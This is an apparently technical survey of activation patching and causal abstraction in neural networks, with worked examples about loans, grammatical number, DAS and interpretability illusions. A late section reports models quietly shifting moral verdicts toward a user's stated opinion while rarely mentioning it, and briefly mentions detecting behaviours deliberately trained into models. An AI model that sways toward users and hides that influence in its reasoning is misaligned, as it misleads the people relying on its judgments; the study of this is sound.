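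The inserted value comes from a counterfactual input, so an indirect effect always involves a pair of inputs. If the original input is "The manager" and the source is "The managers", the two runs differ only in number, and the patch can transfer only what follows from that difference. If the source is "The nurse", an activation that encodes only number would have the same value in both runs, so patching it would have no effect. If the source is "The nurses", the runs would differ in both number and occupation, so the experimenter could not tell which difference changed a later word.

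Mueller and colleagues observe that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For example, they test whether a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses "Mary" over a random name, which is not the same as how it produces "Mary" in the first place. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of counterfactual input to study multiple-choice questions. One changes the letter of the correct option and the other changes its content, and a component could matter for only one of them.

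*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a source input that changes the relevant information and as little else as possible, and patching in unrelated states as a control. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results depend on the inputs, the size of the patched component and the measure of behaviour. A report that "this attention head handles agreement" is therefore incomplete without the inputs, the component and the measure used.

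### Other values to insert

Researchers also replace activations with values that do not come from a chosen source input. The question changes with the value.

| Inserted value | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|
| Value from a chosen source input | Whether the activation carries the difference between the two inputs |
| Zero | Whether the output changes when the activation is switched off |
| Mean over many inputs | Whether the output depends on how this input differs from the average |
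| Value from a random input (resampling) | Whether the output depends on anything specific to this input |
| Original value plus random noise | Whether the output depends on the activation's exact value |

Suppose a neuron's value is 8 after singular subjects and 10 after plural ones. Setting it to 10 when the model processes "The manager" tests whether the neuron can make the model more likely to predict "are". Setting it to the mean, 9, removes the information about grammatical number. Setting it to 0 is a much bigger change than any subject produces, so the model's response may have little to do with grammatical number. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero a poor choice unless it is the activation's default value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) add in *Causal Abstraction* that removing a concept from a network can show whether the network uses it, but not how.

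The choice of replacement values can make a large difference. Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that account for a network's behaviour on a task. They scored how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full network's, with 0 as a perfect match. On the sentences about Mary and John, circuits that one search method found in the small version of GPT-2 scored 0.03 when the search used values from source inputs. They scored 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used values optimised to do as little damage as possible, while random circuits scored 0.75. However, the scoring also used values from source inputs, which favoured circuits found in the same way.

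Patching can also run in either direction. Inserting a source activation into the base run tests whether that activation is enough to change the output, while inserting a base activation into the source run tests whether the source output depends on the activation being replaced. Many papers call the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted", but they patch in different directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* inserts clean values into the corrupted run, and *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* does the opposite. Geiger and colleagues define the indirect effect as the part of the total effect that disappears when z is set back to its base value in the source run.

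The two directions can give different results. For example, a model might write "are" only if two activations both indicate a plural. Inserting one of these activations from the run on "The managers" into the run on "The manager" then changes nothing, while restoring one to its singular value in the run on "The managers" brings back "is". *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* infers from an effect near zero that a component is not on a causal path between the changed input and the output. That inference is too strong, since each activation in this example is on such a path but has no effect when patched alone into the base run.

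### Replacing everything that later layers receive

Suppose we split a network into an earlier part, e, and a later part, g. The earlier part turns the input x into a state s = e(x), which is everything the later part receives, and the output is g(s). If we run the network on the base input x but replace the whole state with e(x′), the state produced by a source input x′, the output is g(e(x′)). This is the network's output on x′, because nothing from the base input reaches the later part. If we split the network before the first layer, the state is the input itself, so an input intervention is a patch of the whole state.

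The loan program that first computes A := 5X₂ has a state with two values, income and A. Patching A alone reproduces the source state only if both applicants have the same income. Suppose the base input is the refused application, with an income of $75,000, and the source applicant has an income of $60,000 and savings of $32,000. The bank refuses the source applicant too, because the total is $220,000. Inserting the source value of A, 160,000, into the base run combines the base applicant's income with the source applicant's savings. The total is then $235,000, and the bank grants the loan, although it refused both original applications.

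In a transformer such as GPT-2, the state at each layer contains a vector for every word. GPT-2 computes each word's vectors from that word and the words before it, so the vectors for "The" are the same whether "manager" or "managers" follows. Replacing the whole vector for "manager" with the one for "managers" between any two layers therefore gives exactly the probabilities for "The managers", because nothing else in the state differs. Finding this full effect in an experiment only confirms how the architecture works.

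Patching is more informative on longer inputs, such as the base "The key to the cabinets" and the source "The keys to the cabinets". Before the first layer, the runs differ only at "key", so patching that word's vector has the full effect and patching the vector for "cabinets" has none. After the last layer, the effects are reversed, because the model predicts the next word from only the last word's vector. Patching each word at each layer in between shows where the information about grammatical number moves from "key" to "cabinets".

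Smaller patches can have much weaker effects. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched selected groups of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Patching one group recovered about 11% of the change in output probabilities in each of two models, built on Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Patching two groups together recovered 16% and 19%, so most of the effect travelled through other parts of the network.

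### The gender bias study of 2020

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought indirect effects into the study of language models. They used prompts such as "The nurse said that" as base inputs and made the source inputs by replacing the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. For the nurse prompt, they measured P(he)/P(she). In their worked example, this ratio was 0.14 (3.1%/22.4%) for "nurse" and 13.1 (31.5%/2.4%) for "man", a total effect of about 93.

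Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions produced 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112.3 for the small version of GPT-2 and 225.2 for the largest. With random weights, the small version's total effect was 0.12, so the bias came from training, not the architecture.

Vig and colleagues then patched neurons at the profession word. In the small model, patching 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the words before the first layer) or the first layer. They concluded that the bias was concentrated in a small part of the network. This result is less striking because replacing all the embedding neurons at the profession word is the same as changing the word, which guarantees the full effect. The model has 12 layers plus the embeddings, so the embeddings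 contain about 8% of the neurons, and the experiment showed that about half as many were enough.

Their experiment on attention is stronger evidence of concentration. In sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they replaced the weights that determine how much each attention head draws on each word with the weights from a source input that had "he" instead. Replacing the weights in ten of the small model's 144 heads matched the effect of replacing them in all 144, although many of the other heads reduced the effect.

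When Vig and colleagues replaced all the neurons together, the effect was 112.3, while the neurons' individual effects added up to 4.0. They took this as evidence that neurons amplify one another. Part of the gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. If each of two activations multiplies the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9 on its own, but their joint effect is 99. They report that their results were robust to other measures of effect.

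Finlayson and colleagues applied the same approach to subject-verb agreement. When the verb immediately followed the subject, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, and the indirect effects of the most important neurons grew towards the last layer. When other words came between subject and verb, the indirect effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the top. The researchers inferred that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. But the pattern would be weak evidence for this if they patched neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession word. The fall to zero would then be inevitable, because the top layer's vector for "key" cannot influence the word after "cabinets".

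### Replacing part of a vector

One neuron often helps to represent several concepts, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Replacing a whole vector then changes too much, and replacing a single neuron changes a little of everything. A more selective patch replaces the vector's values only along chosen directions. Let h_b and h_s be the vectors from the base and source runs, and let V be a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. The patched vector is:

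h_new = h_b + VVᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The product VVᵀ keeps the part of h_s − h_b that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. Suppose h_b = (2, 0) and h_s = (0, 4), and the chosen direction gives both neurons equal weight. The patched vector is then (3, 1). Its two values add up to 4, as in the source run, and the first is still 2 more than the second, as in the base run. If the model encodes the subject's number in the sum and something else in the difference between the two values, this patch changes only the number. Replacing either neuron alone with its source value would change both the sum and the difference. If V contains every direction, the formula returns h_s, which is the same as replacing the whole vector.

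Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the right directions. It starts with random directions and adjusts them until patching along them changes the network's output as a hypothesis predicts.

### Testing a hypothesis about the computation

Causal abstraction makes hypotheses about what a network's internal components do precise. A researcher proposes a simple causal model, called the high-level model, and an alignment that assigns a group of neurons to each variable in that model. Geiger and colleagues describe three operations that turn the network into the high-level model: ignoring the neurons that have no counterpart, merging each remaining group into one variable, and merging the many numerical values of each group into a few meaningful ones. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching results.

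In their framework, a behavioural test corresponds to a high-level model with two variables, where the input causes the output. LIME is an example, because it gives the same explanation for any two classifiers with the same behaviour. Mediation analysis adds a third variable, Z, between input and output, so that one can claim that a change in the input affects the output entirely through Z. This claim can be true of one network and false of another that behaves identically, so input changes alone cannot test it. The claim is informative only if Z is smaller than the whole state, since the whole state always carries the entire effect.

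A variable that mediates an effect may have no clear meaning. Testing what a group of neurons represents requires a high-level model that specifies the variable's values and their effects. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One hypothesis is that a network first computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second does (Y₂), and then compares the results.

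| Run | First pair | Second pair | Y₁ | Y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | true | false | false |
| Source input | square, triangle | triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base input with Y₁ from the source | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | false | false | true |

The high-level model predicts that patching Y₁ will change the output to "true", although both inputs receive "false" on their own. The researcher then patches the neurons assigned to Y₁ and checks whether the network also outputs "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two outputs agree:

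accuracy = (pairs of base and source inputs with the same patched output in both models) / (all pairs tested).

With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 pairs to test for each variable. A high score should be compared with the score that irrelevant neurons would get. Suppose the network answers every question correctly, but the neurons assigned to Y₁ have no effect. Any two shapes match with probability 1/3, so Y₁ has the same value in base and source with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. In those cases the output should not change, so the irrelevant neurons would score about 56%. When the source is always the same as the base, the patch does nothing and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy.

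### A benchmark of internal variables

Mueller and colleagues used interchange intervention accuracy to compare methods on several language models. For multiple-choice science questions, they proposed that a model first computes the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. They chose source inputs whose correct position and option letters differed from those in the base question, so that patching each variable should produce a different output. Patching the position should produce the letter at the source's position in the base question, while patching the letter should produce the source's correct letter.

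For addition, they tested whether models carry the one as people do on paper. The carried digit is 1 in the base, 17 + 25, and 0 in the source, 30 + 47. Patching the source's digit into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. Each cell shows the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Mueller and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly without a patch. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a vector in terms of many more features, few of which are active at once.

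| What the patch replaces | Position of the answer | Answer itself | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 47% (72%) | 68% (100%) | 35% (45%) |
| Selected neurons | 69% (82%) | 85% (100%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55% (67%) | 74% (94%) | 38% (55%) |
| Directions found by DAS | 74% (84%) | 88% (99%) | 54% (65%) |

Patching the whole vector scored 100% for the answer, as expected, because a late enough patch at the last word replaces everything that determines the output. The position is a better test because the patch must change it without also bringing in the source's answer. DAS did clearly better than the whole vector on this test, but it has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesis itself. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary neurons, although researchers designed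 the features to be better units of analysis.

Every method gives weak results for the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a way that linear directions cannot isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which one team used non-linear mappings to improve on the earlier scores for internal variables. More flexible mappings can also make a match easier to obtain, so such gains need careful controls.

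### The smallest change to the activations

We can search for the smallest change to the activations that flips the output, just as we can for inputs. With s for the state at some layer and g for the rest of the network, the problem is:

minimise d(s, s′) over all s′, subject to g(s′) giving a different label from g(s).

This search returns a list of activation values on the decision boundary of the later layers, not a new application or sentence. There may be no input that produces those values.

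Even when an input does produce the changed internal values, that input is generally not the nearest counterfactual input. For the refused applicant, the smallest Euclidean change to the form was $962 more in income and $4,808 more in savings. Inside the program, the state consists of income (75,000) and five times savings (125,000), and the two values must add up to more than 225,000. The smallest Euclidean change to this state raises each value by 12,500, which corresponds to $12,500 more in income and $2,500 more in savings on the form. The decision rule and type of distance are the same, but a dollar of savings adds more to the distance inside the program than on the form.

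The size of an internal change also depends partly on how someone wrote the program. The change has a length of about 17,678 in this program, but the equivalent change has a length of only 3,536 in the other loan program, which divides income by five instead of multiplying savings. The same is true of neural networks, since doubling an activation and halving the weights applied to it leaves the output unchanged. Distances between inputs also depend on units, but a person can at least judge what $5,000 in savings means. Dividing the change in each activation by that activation's usual variation across inputs removes the arbitrary units. The distance then measures how unusual the change is for the network, which is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't measure how much effort an applicant would need to get a different decision.

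Researchers can also fix the source input and search for the fewest components that need replacing. Vig and colleagues found ten attention heads this way. Some methods in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues learn a mask that switches connections on or off, with a penalty for keeping too many. Counting components or connections inside the network is like counting changed entries on a form. The count depends on how the researcher divides the network, because a single attention head contains many individual values.

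Researchers can also move an activation only part of the way from its base value to its source value. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) does this in both directions, with models that judge whether a combination of image and text is safe. The inserted value is (1 − ε)a_b + εa_s, where a_b and a_s are the base and source activations and ε is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The smallest ε that flips the output is easy to compare between layers because it is a unitless fraction, but it depends on the source input. In the loan example, A has to move just over a fifth of the way before the bank grants the loan if the source applicant has savings of $50,000, but almost the whole way if the source applicant has $30,001. The change in A that flips the decision is the same in both cases.

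## What input changes and internal changes reveal about each other

Two circuits can give the same output on every input but compute it differently. Suppose the inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1. A split circuit computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), and a joint circuit computes a AND (b OR c). Both output 1 exactly when a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, like a lender that requires proof of identity and either savings or a guarantor.

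When all three inputs are 1, changing a alone flips the output of either circuit, and so does changing b and c together. The circuits therefore have the same minimal flipping sets. As with the two loan programs, we can distinguish the circuits only by changing an intermediate value.

| Change, starting with all inputs at 1 | Output of split circuit | Output of joint circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 0 |
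| Set b to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set b and c to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set (a AND b) to 0 | 1 | no such value |
| Set (b OR c) to 0 | no such value | 0 |

Setting (a AND b) to 0 in the split circuit leaves (a AND c) at 1, so the output stays at 1. In the joint circuit, b and c can affect the output only through (b OR c), so setting that value to 0 changes the output to 0. These tests are easy because we know what each intermediate value stands for. In a trained network, we first have to find which activations, if any, correspond to (b OR c).

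In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied the same problem in transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They turned each algorithm into 100 different networks, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the networks' activations. Their score is 0 if a network's activations are always more similar to those of another network with the same algorithm than to those of the network it is being compared with. It is 1 if similarity does not help to tell those two networks apart. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, although all the networks gave nearly the same answers. A low score shows that two networks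 work differently, but it does not show how either one works.

### Causes that a single internal change misses

Suppose a circuit makes two copies of its only input, a, called x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁ OR x₂. When a is 1, changing it to 0 flips the output. Setting only x₁ or only x₂ to 0 does not, because the other copy is still 1. Someone who tested one copy at a time would conclude that neither carries the input's influence, although the input affects the output only through these copies. A reachable state is a combination of internal values that some input produces. This circuit has two, one where both copies are 0 and one where both are 1. Setting only one copy to 0 while a is 1 creates a state that no input produces.

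An outcome is overdetermined when each of several causes is enough to produce it, as with the loan applicant whose income and savings were each enough for approval. Mueller gives an example with two neurons that can each raise a third neuron's activation almost to its maximum, so switching off either one barely lowers it. He argues that redundancy is common in networks, since engineers can remove many components with little loss of performance. But he acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect of its own.

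Researchers have found a related pattern, called preemption, in language models. When they switch off certain attention heads, backup heads that normally contribute little take over their function. A small circuit with the same behaviour has x₁ := a, x₂ := a AND NOT x₁, and the output x₁ OR x₂. When a is 1, x₁ is 1 and the backup x₂ is 0. Setting x₁ to 0 changes x₂ to 1, so the output stays at 1.

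Mueller writes that switching off single components would reveal the main component but not its backup. That is true if the backup restores only part of the effect, but in this circuit it restores all of it, so the test reveals neither component. Halpern's definition of an actual cause identifies the main component because it allows us to hold x₂ at its actual value, 0, while changing x₁. The output then falls to 0, so x₁ is a cause on its own. In the copying circuit, x₂'s actual value is 1, so holding it fixed doesn't change the result, and only the two copies together count as a cause. Holding other values fixed made no difference for a classifier's independent inputs, but it matters inside a network, where changing one component can change others.

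An internal change can also have an effect that no input change has. Mueller uses a philosopher's example of a hiker who sees an approaching boulder, ducks and survives. As a circuit, ducking is b := a, where a is 1 if there is a boulder, and survival is b OR NOT a. The hiker survives whether a is 0 or 1, but dies if a is 1 and someone sets b to 0. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. A classifier built like this would have no counterfactual inputs, although patching b would make b look decisive.

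Mueller expects most dependencies between distant neurons to be non-transitive, because influence travels along so many paths. Transitivity holds if all influence passes through a bottleneck and the earlier component can give that bottleneck any of its possible values. The whole state of a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret easily.

A search for the components behind a behaviour can therefore miss those that explain how an important component gets its value if it keeps only components that affect the output. In Pythia 70M, a small open language model, an earlier search had found a feature that promotes the next number in a list, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then into features for increasing sequences. He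 also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test texts more than the skill of counting.

His main remedy is to test components by switching them both on and off. In the copying circuit, switching x₁ off when a is 1 has no effect, but switching it on when a is 0 changes the output to 1. This second test detects x₁, but switching on a single copy also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. He also recommends using more varied inputs and changing several components at once. Even the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 form more than 10⁴³ possible sets, too many to test, so he suggests a search that adds one component at a time. To improve these methods, researchers could build small networks with known redundancy and check whether a method finds it.

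### Internal states that no input produces

Unreachable states can make a component look important when it isn't. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 0 for singular subjects and 4 for plural ones, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would make the network write "are" if it became active, but it is 0 for every input. With a singular base input and a plural source input, patching either neuron or both doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction that weights the two neurons equally combines the base state (0, 0) and the source state (4, 0) into (2, 2), which activates the second neuron and makes the network write "are".

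Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The patched direction seems to both encode grammatical number and control the verb, but it gets each property from a different neuron. DAS can easily find such directions, because its training rewards any patch that has the desired effect. Makelov and colleagues found one in a language model completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The direction seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer it was in contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests, and they do not conclude that patching along directions is useless.

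Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply, objecting that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. Part of the difficulty is that the same network has more than one correct description. In the example, we could also describe the state by the sum and the difference of the two neurons. A plural subject raises both the sum and the difference by 4. The second neuron equals half the sum minus half the difference, so the two effects on it cancel. On this description, the patch separates two real influences that normally balance each other. Makelov and colleagues consider this reading but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel. Under either description, changing the subject to a plural never changes the verb through this layer, so the direction does not explain why the network normally writes "are". If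 patching part of a layer has an effect but patching the whole layer has none, the effect may be an illusion, although a real influence that another one offsets would produce the same pattern.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions often produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first value of the point (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that patching individual neurons will eventually produce points outside the natural region if that region has almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the neurons. In tests of three common methods, including DAS, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from each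 other.

Such a difference can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a value, for example, changing it from 3 to 5 has no effect on the output, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other activations. The table shows a harmful case from Grant and colleagues. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three neurons is active, and otherwise to class B. To change the output from class B to class A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' average activations in the preceding layer.

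| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, type 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, type 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either type | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, type 1, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, type 2, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The change flips the class of both types of B input. For type 1, it does so through neuron 3, which no natural input activates, so the flip is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they move the altered activations to the nearest point between the natural A activations, and regard this as confirmation. But that point is the average of the two types of A, and the network doesn't assign it to class A by their own equations. No input in the example produces this average, so the failure to flip the class there is also hard to interpret.

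An altered state can also seem normal in one context and produce an unnatural output in another. When Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context value to the network, the same change produces class A in some contexts and class C in others, even though natural inputs would never receive class C there.

One proposal is to train DAS with a penalty that pulls each patched vector towards the average of natural activations with the intended combination of values. On an artificial task, this reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while more than 99% of patches still had the predicted effect. Directions trained with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. The penalty lowers the risk of activating unused pathways but does not eliminate it.

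*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score answers, automatically records the mean and spread of each component's activations on ordinary inputs, then flags patched activations that lie unusually far from the mean. If a flagged patch also has an effect of at least 10% of the original difference in output, the library classifies it as potentially spurious. This check would miss the problem in the copying circuit, because 0 is a normal value for x₁ and only the combination with x₂ = 1 is impossible. It would also miss impossible combinations created by any patch that replaces a whole component with its value on another ordinary input.

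### When a network can match any algorithm

A successful patch supports a hypothesis about a network only if the match could easily have failed. Causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler causal model through an alignment, and DAS considers only linear alignments. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, and under their assumptions, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task.

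The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different states in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has a state that leads to it. A state then identifies the input that produced it, so an alignment could in principle work like a lookup table. The table would map each state to the value the algorithm computes on that input, and each swapped value to a state from which the network gives the output the algorithm requires. A network that computes the same function as the split and joint circuits could therefore match both perfectly, each through its own alignment.

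Sutter and colleagues also trained such alignments, using small reversible networks as non-linear maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of items, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, and they scored over 80% even on a network with random weights. On Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot complete the sentences about names, the non-linear maps scored 100%.

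Some alignments can still be informative. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting and note that it may be impossible to learn or may fail on new inputs. One algorithm they tested on the pairs stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the limited size of their maps. The map's complexity also matters. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. A high score is therefore better evidence when the map is simple. Researchers have not agreed on how to weigh simplicity against accuracy, but they can at least report how well the same kind of map does on a network with random weights.

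### Making an internal change correspond to an input change

One way to connect the two kinds of intervention is to train a network so that they have the same effect. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes a method suited to CEBaB, the collection of restaurant reviews that people rewrote. It trains a second network, the proxy, to imitate the classifier that someone wants to explain. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the training objective as:

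L = L_factual + λ L_counterfactual.

The factual term penalises the proxy for differing from the classifier on the original review. To imitate a change in service, training replaces the part of the proxy's activations reserved for service with its value on another review. The counterfactual term, weighted by λ, then penalises any difference between the proxy's output and the classifier's output on a version of the original review with the service changed. Another version of the method adds a special marker for the desired change to the review instead of swapping activations.

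After training, the same swap estimates how the classifier would respond to an edited review, so no one has to write the edit. Training made the swap correspond to a change in service, but the original classifier may not represent service in a separate place. A proxy can therefore predict the effects of edits without revealing how the classifier works.

Other methods use input changes to find an activation change that removes a concept. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* tries to reduce the influence of race in a transformer that makes predictions from tables. It takes the difference between the activations for a person's record and those for a counterfactual record with a different race, then adds a multiple of that difference to the activations of new cases. Some counterfactual records changed only the race entry, while in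 others a language model also changed features that it classified as affected by race.

The table shows results for predicting urinary infections in children and reoffending by criminal defendants. The effect of race is the average change in predicted probability when race changes. A negative number means that the method reduced this effect. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Source of the direction | Effect of race, infections | Accuracy, infections | Effect of race, reoffending | Accuracy, reoffending |
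|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, race entry only | −0.154 | −5.5 | −0.089 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending, race entry only | −0.125 | −1.0 | +0.165 | −2.5 |
| Infections, language model edits | −0.021 | 0 | −0.018 | −2.0 |
| Reoffending, language model edits | −0.088 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.6 |

Changing only the race entry gave larger reductions in the effect of race than the language model's edits did, but it generally lowered accuracy more, and in one case it made the effect much larger. The study suggests that records changed this way can be unrealistic, so the resulting direction may represent more than race.

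These results are weak evidence about where the network uses race. The study chose layer 10 because switching it off reduced the effect of race more than switching off any other layer did, but the reduction was only 1.6%. The added vector had a length of 75. If the layer's 192 activations have a variance of about 1, as normalisation usually ensures, the layer's activation vector has a length of only about 14. Adding the vector would then push the network far from its usual states, and might weaken the effect of race partly by making the network less responsive to everything.

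### A fixed response under two prompts

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026) examines how editing a prompt affects a language model's activations and wording. Versions of Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 read posts about ethical conflicts and judged whether each poster was in the wrong. Some prompts added that the user thought the poster was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. But only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses mentioned the suggestion, according to a keyword search followed by manual checks.

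A model can respond to the same prompt in many ways, which makes it hard to compare two runs. The study therefore keeps the text of a response fixed, runs the model on it with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and compares the next-word probabilities at every point. It then trains a small network to alter the activations in the middle of the model, so that a run with one prompt gives the same probabilities as a run with the other.

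With DeepSeek, these alterations removed 47.8% of the difference in probabilities. When the researchers instead trained the small network to reproduce the other run's activations, its alterations removed only 20.4%, and with Gemma they could increase the difference. This training brought the activations closer to their targets, so activations can be close to those of another run without producing similar behaviour.

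One can turn an internal change back into text by listing the words it makes more or less likely. In a post about a complaint to flight attendants, the researchers made an internal change at a single indent to imitate removing the suggestion. Gemma became more likely to write that the attendants had treated the author "unfairly" and less likely to write that the author felt "dismissed". Many of the most influential changes were at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, or in the question.

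The trained alterations might have activated pathways that the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also patched in the model's own activations at these positions. The patches left most of the difference in place, but each outperformed patches at the same number of random positions by a factor of 2.3 to 8.1. This is stronger evidence than the trained alterations provide because every inserted value comes from a real run, although there may still be no input that produces the mixture of patched and unpatched values.

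### Predicting the effect of an edit from activations

If activations show what drives a model's behaviour, reading them should help people predict what an edit to the prompt will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for its results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An automated system ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour.

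Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some tests it could also use one of three tools for reading activations. One answers questions about them, one describes them in ordinary language, and the third lists active features with a short description of each. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models studied, whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them.

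The tools' output usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not how the two were related. For the tool that describes activations in ordinary language, the output included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The tools sometimes gave the predictor useful information and sometimes misled it, and these effects cancelled out.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* cites this as evidence that activation-based tools do not improve predictions of counterfactual behaviour made from a model's written reasoning. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because its tools could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching because it could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. They also studied only behaviour that a clear edit to the prompt could explain.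 The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviours that others deliberately trained into a model. The cause of such behaviours often appears in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt.

In a separate experiment, models trained to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour got better at doing so on new cases, including conversations from a different source. But Qwen3-8B learned to predict Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour as well as Llama did, and Llama learned to predict Qwen's as well as Qwen did. The models therefore seem to have learned general facts about the behaviour they were predicting, and there was no sign that they could draw on their own internal states.

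### Which internal counterfactuals can be checked

Anyone with access to a model can check a prediction about an edited prompt by running the model on it. Researchers disagree about whether claims about internal changes can be checked this way too. Mueller wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation. Geiger and colleagues similarly write that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with "perfect precision and accuracy", unlike those of brains or economies. But Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, argued in 2026 that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision.

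Mueller uses "counterfactual" for any activation that a component would not naturally have on a given input, so setting a neuron to 0 is enough to create one. But Joshi and colleagues call this an intervention, and use "counterfactual" only for what would have happened in one particular run.

The distinction makes little practical difference when the change is precisely specified. Suppose a language model complied with a harmful request, and we want to know whether it would have refused if the output of a certain attention head had been 0. If we still have the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to select each word, we can repeat the run with that one change, just as a bank can rerun a refused application.

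Many claims about networks are less precise. In the backup circuit, the output would have been 1 without x₁ if the backup could respond, but not if we hold the backup at its actual value. We can easily run both versions, but the results don't show which one the claim was about. Joshi and colleagues similarly write that a claim of necessity requires a model that specifies what stays fixed. They add that a successful patch shows only that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour. Calling it "the mechanism" implies that no other component could do the same, which the patch did not test.

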